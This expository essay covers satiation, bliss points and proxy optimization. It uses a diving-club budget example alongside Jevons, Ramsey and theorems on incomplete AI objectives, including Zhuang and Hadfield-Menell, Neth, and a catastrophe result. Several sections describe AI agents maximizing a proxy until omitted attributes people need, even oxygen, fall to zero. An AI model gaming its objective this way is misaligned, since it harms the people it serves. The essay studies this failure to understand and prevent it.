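# Satiation and bliss points in true utility when a proxy is maximized

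## Satiation, bliss points and proxies that leave things out

Satiation means having enough of something that more of it adds nothing to how well things go. Economists have written about satiation in people's wants since the nineteenth century. It becomes a practical problem when an agent, such as an employee on commission or an AI system trained to raise a score, acts on other people's behalf by following a simplified measure of what they want. The measure can keep rising as the agent provides more of something, long after those people have enough of it. Any resources the agent uses past that point are no longer available for the other things they care about.

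### True utility, proxies and a budget

We can describe a state of the world as a list of amounts, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), one for each attribute, or feature that people care about. True utility, U(s), is a number for how good the state is, counting every attribute. A proxy is the objective that an agent maximizes in place of true utility, and it counts only some of the attributes. Those it counts are called rewarded attributes, and the rest are called omitted attributes.

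People use proxies because true utility is hard to measure and harder to write down. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists some familiar ones: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Neth concentrates on proxies that leave out some of what people value, which he calls subset proxies, because people can often measure only a few features of a complex value. Other proxies include everything that matters but weigh it wrongly, or count something people do not value because it usually accompanies something they do.

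Leaving an attribute out of the proxy would do little harm if resources were unlimited, since an agent could raise the rewarded attributes without taking anything from the rest. A limited budget forces a trade-off. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, gives breathable oxygen as an example of a need that can be satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but the same person, with enough air, stops thinking about oxygen and doesn't keep stockpiling canisters at home.

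Suppose that a diving club hands its yearly equipment money to a buyer and judges the buyer only by the number of full canisters in the shed. Canisters are the rewarded attribute. The boat's fuel, the radio and the first-aid kit are omitted attributes. If the club has x canisters at price p, and an amount y of everything else at price q, then a budget B allows any purchase with

px + qy ≤ B.

While some of the money is unspent, buying another canister doesn't reduce what else the club can have. Once the buyer has committed all of it, each extra canister means p/q fewer units of everything else. The members may welcome that exchange when they have two canisters and be appalled by it when they have two hundred. More generally, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, says that an optimizer whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme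 values.

The model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), built to study AI systems with incomplete objectives, has the same elements, but it assumes that true utility rises strictly with every attribute. This rules out satiation and bliss points, such as the diver's bliss point for oxygen.

### Three curves that look alike at the start

Let v(x) be what an amount x of one attribute contributes to true utility, with the other attributes held constant. Its slope, v′(x), is the marginal utility, the gain per unit from a small increase in x. Three kinds of curve rise more and more slowly at first but differ in what happens later.

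With diminishing returns alone, each unit adds less than the one before it, but always adds something. The curve v(x) = log(1 + x), whose slope is 1/(1 + x), has diminishing returns and grows without limit. The curve v(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, whose slope is e⁻ˣ, also has diminishing returns, but it approaches 1 without ever reaching it. A limit on value like this is easy to confuse with satiation, but they differ, because someone with this curve can never gain more than 1 in total from the attribute and still prefers more of it to less at every level.

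Satiation means that the slope of v(x), the true utility from an attribute at level x, reaches zero and stays there. The lowest level at which more of the attribute adds nothing is the satiation point, x*. The simplest formula is v(x) = min(x, x*), which rises in a straight line to a corner at x* and is flat after that. In a smoother version, v(x) = x − x²/(2x*) up to x* and stays at x*/2 beyond it, so the slope, 1 − x/x*, falls steadily to zero at x*.

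The third curve is a hump, such as v(x) = 2bx − x², which has slope 2(b − x). It rises until x = b, where it peaks at b², and then falls. At x = 2b the attribute is worth the same as having none of it, and beyond that it does net harm. The level b is a bliss point, the level at which true utility is highest. Economists also use the term more broadly for any bundle of goods that a person likes at least as well as every other.

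The English economist William Stanley Jevons described diminishing, zero and negative marginal utility in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871). In his main example, a quart of water a day saves a person from a miserable death, and several gallons more are useful for cooking and washing. Past a certain quantity, the utility of additional water sinks gradually to zero, and it may turn negative when further supplies become a nuisance or a danger. Jevons thought it a general law that the marginal utility of a good (he called it the "final degree of utility") eventually decreases as the quantity grows, but not that it always reaches zero. He thought it may do so for simple bodily needs such as food, water and air, but that the desire for "articles of taste, science, or curiosity" has hardly any limit.

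Jevons also distinguished total from marginal utility. People cannot live without water, but they place almost no value on another glass because they normally have plenty. More of a vital attribute can therefore be a poor use of the next unit of money, so a proxy chosen because its attribute is vital may be a bad guide.

Jevons measured bread in pounds per day and noted that people may want a surplus for later use, so a satiation point applies to a period of time and shifts if the good can be stored. The club might sensibly hold more canisters than it needs this weekend. The three curves are also hard to tell apart at small quantities, because value rises at a decreasing rate in all of them. Someone who has seen only shortage can't tell whether more will eventually be useless or harmful, since that depends on quantities nobody has yet tried.

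### Enough of one thing and enough of everything

A person who has all the oxygen they want still wants other things. If true utility is

U(x, y) = min(x, x*) + log(1 + y),

then more x adds nothing beyond x*, while more y always adds something. This person has satiated in oxygen and will never satiate overall. For the whole to satiate, every part must, as in min(x, x*) + min(y, y*), where nothing improves once x has reached x* and y has reached y*. If Anyone Builds It makes the point about people first: add a satiable preference for oxygen to an insatiable preference for improving the world, and the result is an insatiable set of preferences. The page then applies the same addition to AI systems with many goals, of which one open-ended goal would be enough.

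Maximizing a proxy causes trouble when people have enough of the attribute it rewards but still want other things. When the diving club's buyer spends spare money on a pointless canister, the members lose because the money could have gone to something they still lack. They would lose nothing if they already had enough of everything.

Adding up separate curves is a simplification, since the value of one attribute can depend on the amount of another. Economists often use the formula u = min(x₁, x₂) for goods that work only in pairs. If each canister needs its own regulator, the device that feeds air to the diver, then any canisters beyond the number of regulators are worthless until somebody buys more regulators. The satiation point for canisters therefore equals the number of regulators, and an agent that buys only canisters reaches it sooner than one that buys both.

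### Ramsey's Bliss

Frank Ramsey introduced the word "bliss" to economics in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), which analyses how much of its income a nation should save. Saving reduces enjoyment now but adds to capital, which allows more enjoyment later. Ramsey considered the highest rate of enjoyment that a community could sustain with a constant stock of capital. As the stock grows, this rate might stop rising at some finite amount of capital, either because more capital no longer produces more income or leisure, or because people have reached the greatest enjoyment they can conceive of. Or it might rise forever towards a finite limit. In each case, Ramsey called the greatest obtainable rate Bliss, or B.

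Ramsey's Bliss is thus broader than a satiation point or the top of a hump. It covers both a curve that goes flat and one that only approaches its ceiling, and extra capital does no harm in any of the cases he lists. Bliss is also a rate of enjoyment, whereas a bliss point is an amount of some attribute. Because Ramsey lumped all goods into a single quantity of consumption, Bliss at a finite level means having enough of everything.

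Ramsey needed the idea of Bliss to compare plans for a community that lives forever. He did not discount future enjoyment, so the community's total enjoyment may be infinite under many different plans, which leaves no way to rank them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains, he instead added up the shortfall from Bliss. That sum is finite if the community closes the gap fast enough, and the best plan minimizes it. From this, Ramsey derived the rule that the rate of saving multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption should equal Bliss minus the present rate of enjoyment.

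Ramsey's illustration puts Bliss at a family income of £5,000 a year, with a utility of 8. Spending £200 gives a utility of 3, which is 5 short of Bliss, and another pound of spending would then add about 1/60 of a unit. A family with £500 should therefore spend £200 and save £300, since 300 × 1/60 = 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Satiation is useful here because having a level that counts as enough makes the problem solvable.

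### Local nonsatiation and free disposal

Later consumer theory mostly assumes satiation away. The standard assumption, local nonsatiation, is that for every bundle of goods s and every distance ε > 0, there is some other bundle within ε of s that the person strictly prefers. The preferred bundle may simply contain less of something unpleasant. The assumption can also hold when a person is satiated in some goods, such as someone who has enough oxygen but would still like a little more of something else. It fails when a person has reached an overall peak or plateau. If both goods are nuisances, as in u = −x₁ − x₂, it fails at the bundle that contains none of either, because no neighbouring bundle is better.

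Local nonsatiation guarantees that people spend all their money, a result known as Walras's law, which lecture slides from Columbia University present as a direct consequence of the assumption. Suppose that a person's best affordable bundle costs less than they have. Then every bundle close enough to it is affordable too, and by local nonsatiation one of these is better, so the first was not the best. Economists use the same assumption to prove that no reallocation of a competitive market's outcome could help one person without hurting another. This result can fail if a consumer who has enough of everything holds goods that do nothing for them and that a neighbour could use.

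Without local nonsatiation, a consumer may leave money unspent, which makes satiation attractive to anyone worried about an agent that uses up everything. But the theory does not imply that the money *will* stay unspent. If the diving club's buyer has a target of x* canisters and gets no credit for any beyond it, every affordable purchase of x* or more earns the same mark, so the buyer has no reason either to spend the rest of the budget or to save it.

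A further assumption, free disposal, holds that people can throw away what they do not want at no cost. Lecture notes on general equilibrium from LSE build it into the definition of a feasible allocation, which requires only that people consume no more of each good than there is. Free disposal turns a hump into a plateau. A person who holds x units can discard some of them, and so gets the maximum of v(z) over z ≤ x. For the hump above, this equals v(x) until the bliss point b and stays at b² from there on.

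Free disposal gives limited protection against a proxy. Throwing away a surplus does not recover the resources used to produce it. The members can discard the unwanted canisters, but they still have no radio. Disposal also helps only if the people burdened by the surplus can do it. An agent whose reward rises with the amount of an attribute will keep the excess if it can, so the attribute can go on doing harm past its bliss point. Some surpluses, such as the water in a flooded cellar, are hard for anyone to remove.

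This leaves two questions. The first is what happens to the omitted attributes, and when true utility begins to fall, if an uncapped proxy keeps rewarding every further unit of an attribute after people have enough of it. The second is whether a capped proxy, which gives no more reward above a set level, helps. A cap removes the agent's reward for going further, but the example of the buyer with a target shows that there may still be nothing left over. A cap may also fall short because, as *If Anyone Builds It* argues, even an AI whose only aim was to paint one particular car red could use extra energy to become more and more sure that the car was red.

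## What an uncapped proxy does once its target is satiated

Suppose that the diving club's buyer has ten units of money to divide. Of these, x go to canisters, which the proxy rewards, and y go to fuel, the radio, the first-aid kit and everything else, which the proxy omits. The members' true utility is

U = u(x) + 2y, where x + y = 10.

Everything else is worth 2 per unit, however much of it the club has. The value of the canisters, u(x), is 8x − x² up to x = 4 and stays at 16 beyond that, so its slope, 8 − 2x, falls steadily to zero at the satiation point. The proxy is x, with no upper limit. At the start all ten units are in everything else, and the buyer moves them to canisters one at a time.

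| Canisters, x | Everything else, y | Value of canisters, u(x) | Value of everything else, 2y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The proxy rises by 1 with every unit moved. True utility rises by 5, then 3, then 1, peaks at 29 when x = 3, and then falls to 16 at x = 10. Up to x = 3, each unit does more good as canisters than it did before. The fourth unit still adds 1 as canisters, but the members lose 2 from everything else. The last six units add nothing as canisters, and the members lose another 12 from everything else.

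The buyer's score climbs at the same rate throughout, so it doesn't reflect the change at x = 3. Asking the members whether they could use another canister wouldn't reveal it either, because at x = 3.5 they could truthfully say yes even though true utility would already be falling. To detect the change, they would have to compare the canister with whatever else the money could buy, which the proxy leaves out.

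The club ends up worse off than it began, with 16 instead of 20. At the start, the members could gain at most 16 from canisters before they had enough. This is the headroom, the true utility still to be gained from a rewarded attribute before it satiates. They had 20 to lose from everything else. More generally, let v(y) be the value of an amount y of the omitted attribute, and let x₀ and y₀ be the starting amounts. If the agent takes the rewarded attribute past its satiation point x* and leaves none of the omitted one, people end up worse off than they started when

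v(y₀) − v(0) > u(x*) − u(x₀).

A club that already had three units in canisters would have a headroom of only 1 and 14 to lose, so it would fall from 29 to 16. The proxy therefore does the most damage to a club that already has the right balance.

### Finding the turning point

Moving a small amount of money from the omitted attribute to the rewarded one adds true utility at the rate u′(x) and removes it at the rate v′(y). True utility therefore rises while u′(x) is larger than v′(y) and falls once it is smaller. The turning point, the level of x at which true utility starts to fall, is where

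u′(x) = v′(y).

In the example, this means 8 − 2x = 2, so x = 3. If neither good has increasing returns, moving more money from y to x never raises u′(x) or lowers v′(y), so true utility never rises again after its peak.

At the satiation point, u′(x) is zero. If the omitted attribute still matters there, v′(y) is above zero, so true utility is already falling and the turning point came earlier. The exception is a curve with a corner. If canisters were worth 4 per unit up to x = 4 and nothing after that, their slope would stay above 2 until the corner, and the turning point and the satiation point would coincide. According to a summary of crop research from Science Societies, the two classic models of how crops respond to fertilizer are the linear-plateau curve, which has a corner, and the quadratic-plateau curve, which has the same shape as u(x).

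The turning point comes earlier when the omitted attribute matters more. If everything else is worth w per unit instead of 2, the turning point is at x = 4 − w/2, and continuing from there to the satiation point lowers true utility by w²/4. That loss is 1 when w = 2. When w = 6, the turning point is at x = 1, and a buyer who stops at the satiation point leaves the members with a utility of 52, down from 60 at the start. When w is 8 or more, even the first canister lowers their utility.

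Farmers face the same condition when they buy nitrogen. Upper Big Blue, a natural resources district in Nebraska, describes a field where the yield stops rising at 194.4 pounds of nitrogen per acre, and it warns against applying that much. The last few pounds before the plateau add some grain, but that grain is worth less than the nitrogen costs.

When goods have different prices, we compare the gain per unit of money spent on each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the added cost. They prove that a state that uses the whole budget is best if every attribute has the same sensitivity, provided that returns to the attributes do not increase and their marginal costs do not fall.

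Sensitivity to an attribute can fall because each further increase takes more resources, even if people never tire of it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a system that recommends content, true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the other two cannot fall below zero. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1, the other two are zero, and true utility is about 14.1. When they ran the example, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell, although the model includes no satiation.

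Small errors near the turning point reduce true utility only slightly. Up to x = 4 in the ten-unit example, true utility equals 29 − (x − 3)², so stopping at 2.5 loses only 0.25. Pannell Discussions' *312. The economics of nitrogen in agriculture* (2018), a blog post, makes the same observation about fertilizer. Profit is nearly flat over a wide range around the best rate, so a farmer can apply somewhat less and lose little profit. Stopping early is not always the safer error. In the ten-unit example, stopping three units short loses 9 and going three units over loses 5, but an agent with an uncapped proxy will not stop at three units over.

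### Changing one assumption at a time

The table below gives true utility at several levels of x when one feature of the example changes. Every version starts at 20.

| Assumption | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 6 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canisters satiate at x = 4 | 29 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| Each unit of canisters always adds at least 1 | 29 | 28.25 | 26.25 | 22.25 |
| Canisters do harm past x = 4 | 29 | 28 | 20 | −20 |
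| Canisters do harm past x = 4, but members can discard them freely | 29 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| Canisters satiate at x = 4 and everything else has diminishing returns | 31.1 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 16 |

In the first case, the members never have enough canisters. The slope of u(x) falls as before until it reaches 1 at x = 3.5, and stays there. The turning point is still x = 3, since the slope passes 2 before it levels off. Beyond x = 3.5, true utility falls by 1 for each further unit and ends at 22.25, which is better than the start but well short of 29. True utility turns down because canisters become worth less than the alternative, which can happen long before they become worthless. Satiation makes the fall after that point steeper.

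The final result depends heavily on how much extra units are still worth when x is large. If the slope stopped falling at 2, true utility would stay at 29 from x = 3 onwards and the proxy would do no damage. If it stopped at about 0.65, the club would end up back at 20. A curve that has a ceiling but no satiation point does almost as badly as one that goes flat. If u(x) = 16(1 − e^(−x/2)), every unit adds something, but true utility peaks at x ≈ 2.8 and ends at 15.9.

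Stuart_Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that diminishing returns partly explain why people fear Goodharting, which means pursuing a proxy past the point where it serves its purpose. He imagines a robot that is 50.1 per cent sure its task is to spend time on a square to its left, and 49.9 per cent sure the correct square is to its right. If every turn on the correct square is worth the same, the robot does best to go left and stay there for ever. If the value of each further turn declines, even very slowly, the robot does best to keep returning to both squares. He thinks people would have nothing to fear from Goodharting if their values were linear and several other conditions held.

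In the ten-unit example, true utility has no turning point if u is linear, but maximizing the proxy can still lower it. If u(x) = 8x, true utility rises from 20 to 80, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes true utility. Neth gives a similar case, in which true utility is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y, so putting everything into y maximizes both. But if u(x) = x, true utility falls steadily from 20 to 10. One of Stuart_Armstrong's conditions excludes this case. It requires the true goal to be among those the robot considers possible, and a proxy that gives everything else no weight does not meet that requirement.

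### Waste and harm past the peak

Now suppose that surplus canisters are a nuisance because they crowd the shed and need regular inspection. The formula 8x − x² then also applies past x = 4, which becomes a bliss point. The turning point is still x = 3, since nothing has changed below 4. After the bliss point, each unit does more damage than the last, so true utility returns to its starting value at x = 6 instead of x = 8 and ends at −20.

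Between x = 4 and x = 10 the club loses 48. Of this, 12 is waste, the value of what the money would otherwise have bought. The remaining 36 is harm caused by the presence of the surplus canisters. If the members can throw canisters away at no cost, they keep four units' worth and end at 16, so they avoid the harm but not the waste.

When disposal is costly, the outcome falls in between. If getting rid of a unit costs the members 1, they will discard canisters until only 4.5 units remain, because below that level another unit does less harm than it would cost to remove. Disposal costs them 5.5 in total and the remaining excess does 0.25 of harm, so they end at 10.25. When a surplus is expensive to remove, its owner may pay someone to take it. For example, operators of large power plants, which are costly to stop and restart, sometimes pay customers to use electricity.

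Whether a surplus is useless or harmful can depend on the case. Too much nitrogen has little effect on a maize crop, but it can make wheat fall over. The difference also matters for estimating the turning point, since people usually have to infer the curve from a limited number of trials. *Quadratic and Quadratic-Plus-Plateau Models for Predicting Optimal Nitrogen Rate of Corn* compares two models fitted to fertilizer trials in Illinois. One is a plain quadratic, which rises to a peak and then falls, and the other is a quadratic that levels off at a plateau, like u(x). The best nitrogen rate estimated with the plain quadratic was 5 to 60 per cent higher, and the comparison favoured the plateau model. The likely reason is that a plain quadratic can fit flat data only by placing its peak somewhere in the middle of the flat part, beyond the point where the crop first had enough.

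### What the omitted attribute is worth

So far, everything else has been worth 2 per unit, however much of it the club had. More realistically, the members would give up their least important purchases first. If v(y) = 3y − 0.1y², ten units are still worth 20, but the first unit the buyer takes away lowers v by 1.1 and the last lowers it by 2.9. The turning point moves slightly later, to x ≈ 3.2, and true utility peaks higher, at 31.1, before falling to the same 16. The proxy's early results therefore look better than in the original example, although the fall is larger.

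The last units can be far more valuable than this if people cannot live without them. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, an economic study of the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, describe an AI system whose objective counts only some of what people consume and leaves out a good such as fresh water or oxygen. Providing this good uses resources without adding to the system's objective, so the system cuts it to the minimum, which will typically be zero. If people need a certain amount to survive, they die when the supply drops below that level. In the diving club, the last unit of everything else might pay for the radio that summons help. True utility would still fall by 2 per unit until x = 9, and the members could not tell from that slow decline how much they would lose with the tenth unit.

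The damage also depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. If the club's insurer requires three units of safety equipment, the buyer has to stop at x = 7 and the members end with a utility of 22, which is better than where they started. If the buyer can instead sell the club's boat to buy more canisters, pushing y down to −5, the members end with 6.

Neth shows that the starting point also matters. In one example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Maximizing the proxy always gives a true utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for people who start with 3 of each attribute and a small gain for people who start with 2 of each.

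Adding the omitted attribute to the proxy does not solve the problem if its weight is wrong. If the buyer earns 3 points for each unit spent on canisters and 2 for each unit spent on anything else, moving a unit to canisters still adds a point, so the buyer still ends at x = 10. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about proxies that count every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. They illustrate it with an AI agent that runs a restaurant and is responsible for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Under some proxies that reward both, the agent's highest-scoring plan gives up satisfaction completely.

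### When nothing is lost

An uncapped proxy does no damage while the rewarded attribute uses resources that nothing else needs. Suppose that only five of the club's ten units are in everything else at the start and the other five are idle. True utility rises from 10 to 26 at x = 4, the satiation point. The fifth idle unit buys canisters that nobody wants, but true utility stays at 26 because that unit had no other use. True utility starts to fall only after x = 5, when the buyer begins to take money from everything else, and it falls to 16.

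Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy causes no loss if the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, provided that the proxy values the rewarded attributes as people do when the omitted ones are at that level. In the ten-unit example, fixing y at 10 leaves no money for canisters, so true utility stays at 20 and the club misses a possible gain of 9. The condition on the proxy also matters. If a separate grant paid for ten units of canisters and left y at 10, true utility would be 36 if surplus canisters were useless, but 0 if they did harm past x = 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that in practice it would be hard to make an agent leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

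Buying too much also does no harm while the members have enough of both goods. Suppose that everything else is worth 2 per unit up to y = 3 and nothing after that. True utility starts at 6, reaches 22 at x = 4 and stays there until x = 7, because the remaining money still covers all the fuel and equipment the members want. Beyond x = 7, the buyer spends the money needed for those three units, and true utility falls to 16. It stays at 22 only if something stops the buyer in time, such as a supplier running out of canisters.

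A larger budget lengthens this safe range, but it makes the proxy worse if people always want more of the omitted attribute. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a general result called Goldilocks' Law. If an agent's abilities are limited enough, some proxy will improve on the present state, even if it conveys very little about what people want. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information.

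The size of the budget has a similar effect in the diving club. Suppose everything else is again worth 2 per unit without limit. If the club has only three units to spend, the best plan is to put them all into canisters, which is what the buyer does when maximizing the proxy. With eight units, the club's true utility is 16 both before and after the buyer maximizes the proxy. With a hundred, it falls from 200 to 16, although the best plan would have raised it to 209.

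## What satiation changes in the theorems on incomplete proxies

The diving club's losses depended on particular curves and prices, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove results about incomplete proxies that hold for any number of attributes and many kinds of cost. Their model assumes there is no satiation, so we need to check which steps of the proofs rely on that assumption.

### The model and its first theorem

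A state in the model is feasible if its cost, C(s), is zero or less and no attribute i is below its lower bound, bᵢ. For the diving club, the cost would be x + y − 10 and both lower bounds would be zero. C and true utility, U(s), are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.

People in the model cannot change the world themselves. They give an agent an incomplete proxy, and the agent moves through feasible states to bring the proxy as close as it can to its highest feasible value. The model does not specify the agent's route or speed.

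Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that strictly increases with each rewarded attribute. If the agent's path settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose instead that an omitted attribute k is above its lower bound at that state. The agent could reduce k by a small amount ε, which would lower the cost C without changing the proxy. Since C is continuous, the agent could then increase some rewarded attribute by a small amount δ and stay within its budget. This would raise the proxy, so the agent had not yet maximized it.

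This argument doesn't use true utility. Neth points out that the theorem requires the proxy, but not true utility, to be strictly increasing. It therefore holds even if people satiate in the rewarded attribute or are harmed by too much of it. A buyer rewarded for canisters will leave the club without fuel or a radio whether the members want four canisters or four thousand. The proof would fail if the proxy were capped, because the extra δ would earn the agent nothing beyond the cap.

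Neth uses this to extend the theorem to proxies that people choose only because they expect a correlation with what they want. Suppose that people care about x alone and reward y because x and y have usually risen together. An agent that maximizes y will reduce x to its minimum. We can think of these people as having a satiation point of zero for y.

Theorem 1 describes only where the agent ends up, not how long it takes to get there. It also does not imply that the final state is bad, because the best feasible state might have none of the omitted attributes, as in the earlier example with true utility x + 2y, the budget x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy y.

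### When the harm has no limit

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which maximizing any incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, ignores the lower bounds and requires that, for every level of true utility u, the set of states within the budget with true utility of at least u is compact. Compact here means closed (the set contains its own boundary) and bounded (it does not stretch to infinity in any direction). An agent that keeps changing the world in one direction must therefore eventually exceed the budget or push true utility below u.

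If Compactness holds and the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing, then for any omitted attribute k and any utility level u, however low, maximizing the proxy leaves true utility at or below u when k's lower bound is low enough.

The proof has four steps:

1. If no feasible state is acceptable, the agent must end below u, and there is nothing more to prove.
2. Otherwise, compactness guarantees that one of the feasible acceptable states has the highest proxy value among them. Call it s*. Because the set of acceptable states is bounded, there is also some level m below which k never falls in any of them.
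3. If k's lower bound is below m, the agent can start from s*, reduce k slightly and spend the saving on a rewarded attribute. This gives a feasible state with a higher proxy value than s*, and so higher than any acceptable state.
4. As the agent brings the proxy to its maximum, it must pass the value at s*. From then on it is in states that are not acceptable, so true utility is below u.

True utility U matters here only because it determines which states are acceptable. Because U is continuous, the set of acceptable states is closed, and the theorem assumes that the set is bounded. None of the four steps requires U to rise with every attribute, so the result also holds when U has satiation points or bliss points.

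Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if Compactness fails, some incomplete proxy avoids this harm, but this result is less secure under satiation. One part of the proof takes the best state available at each level of an omitted attribute, and it works only if these best states use the whole budget. They do if people always want more, but people who have enough of the other attributes might leave some of the budget unused, so this part does not carry over to satiation.

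Satiation also tends to make Compactness easier to satisfy. In the example with true utility x + 2y and budget x + y ≤ 5, Compactness fails because the agent can keep giving up two units of x for one unit of y. Each trade leaves true utility the same and lowers the cost, so the set of acceptable states is unbounded. This is also why the proxy y does no harm. But if people have enough y at 4, true utility is x + 2 min(y, 4). Giving up x for more y past that point achieves nothing for them, and the set of acceptable states is bounded. The table below shows true utility after the agent has maximized y, for three different lower bounds on x.

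| Lower bound on x | Final y | True utility if people always want more y | True utility if y satiates at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| −5 | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| −20 | 25 | 30 | −12 |

Without satiation, people are better off the more x the agent can take from them, but with satiation every further unit it takes is a loss, and Theorem 2 applies.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give sufficient conditions for Compactness. Utility and cost must each be a sum of terms, one for each attribute, and marginal costs must stay above some positive number. Each attribute's sensitivity, the true utility gained per unit of extra cost, must never rise as the amount grows, and must tend to zero. An attribute with constant marginal cost, diminishing returns and a satiation point meets the sensitivity requirement, because its sensitivity falls to zero at a finite amount.

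### Harm with a floor under it

Neth makes two objections to Compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail. One is that Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and in practice a minimum like the one the insurer sets for the diving club may prevent that.

The other objection is that Compactness excludes any true utility that is bounded below. Suppose U is never less than −10, and set u at −11. Every state within the budget is then acceptable. But these states do not form a bounded set, because an agent can always reduce some attribute further and lower the cost. Compactness therefore fails.

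This is a serious limitation, because proxies can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth takes his example with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, which satisfies Compactness, and replaces its true utility, x + y, with the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which stays between 0 and 1. Compactness no longer holds, but people rank all the states exactly as before, the best state still has about 3.32 of each attribute, and an agent that maximizes x still ends up with no y.

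A satiation point limits how much people can gain from an attribute, and a floor limits how much they can lose. Both are plausible for many goods, so a result that allows satiation but not a floor covers only some of the cases that matter. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* avoids the problem by assuming that true reward lies between −1 and 1. It measures harm against a baseline called the contemporary value, the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the world or about what people want. This baseline is harmless because such a policy would accomplish little. A randomly initialized robot, for instance, would probably fall over and lie there. The paper defines catastrophe as an expected reward below a threshold between this baseline and the much lower reward expected from a highly capable agent with an arbitrary goal, so a catastrophe is a large but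 finite loss.

### Balance in place of Compactness

Neth proposes two conditions that do not depend on unlimited harm. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy reduces every omitted attribute to its minimum, so if Minimal Balance holds, the agent cannot end in a state that maximizes true utility.

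Even so, people may be better off than they were before. A stronger condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the start. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Neth gives the example of a university department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. The department might gain from publishing more papers of slightly lower significance, but if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers can make up for it.

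Both conditions allow true utility to have a floor, and neither requires it to rise with every attribute. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on which states are worse than the start. Squeezing true utility into a narrower range, as the sigmoid does, therefore does not affect either condition.

Satiation helps explain why these conditions might hold. Suppose true utility is a sum of separate terms, and the agent has enough resources to satiate people in every rewarded attribute with some left over. If people would value a little more of any omitted attribute, Minimal Balance must hold. A state with every omitted attribute at its minimum cannot be the best, because using the remaining resources on an omitted attribute would improve on it.

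Neth gives a case in which Compactness holds but Minimal Balance fails. The constraint is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither attribute can be negative, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. Increasing x uses up so much of the limit that the best state has no x and about 3.58 of y, so maximizing the proxy is ideal. Now suppose that y beyond 3 adds nothing to true utility. The best state then has 3 of y and about 0.58 of x, with a true utility of about 6.58. The agent still chooses about 3.58 of y and no x, which now gives a true utility of only 6, so maximizing the proxy is no longer ideal.

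### When satiation turns a gain into a loss

Satiation can have a larger effect on Actual Balance. In Neth's example with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, people start with 2 of each attribute, and their true utility rises from 4 to about 4.25 when an agent maximizes x. The starting point uses only 8 of the 20 units of budget, so the agent can at first increase x without reducing y. The table shows what happens when an agent takes resources from y only when it needs them, and compares people who always want more x with people who have enough at 3.

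| Stage | x | y | True utility if people always want more x | True utility if x satiates at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| x reaches the satiation point | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| The spare budget runs out | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Half of y is gone | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 4 |
| The proxy is at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 3 |

With satiation, people end up with 3, which is less than the 4 they started with. The agent behaves the same way and gets the same score in both cases, but with satiation people don't benefit from the last 1.25 units of x. The whole rise in x is then worth only 1 to them, compared with about 2.25 without satiation, so it no longer makes up for the 2 they lose with y.

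Actual Balance fails for the people who always want more x, because a state without any y can be worth 4.25 to them, more than their starting point is worth. It holds for the people who have enough x at 3, because no state without y is worth more than 3 to them. Any satiation point of at least 2 but less than 4 would turn the gain into a loss. With a satiation point of exactly 4, people would neither gain nor lose.

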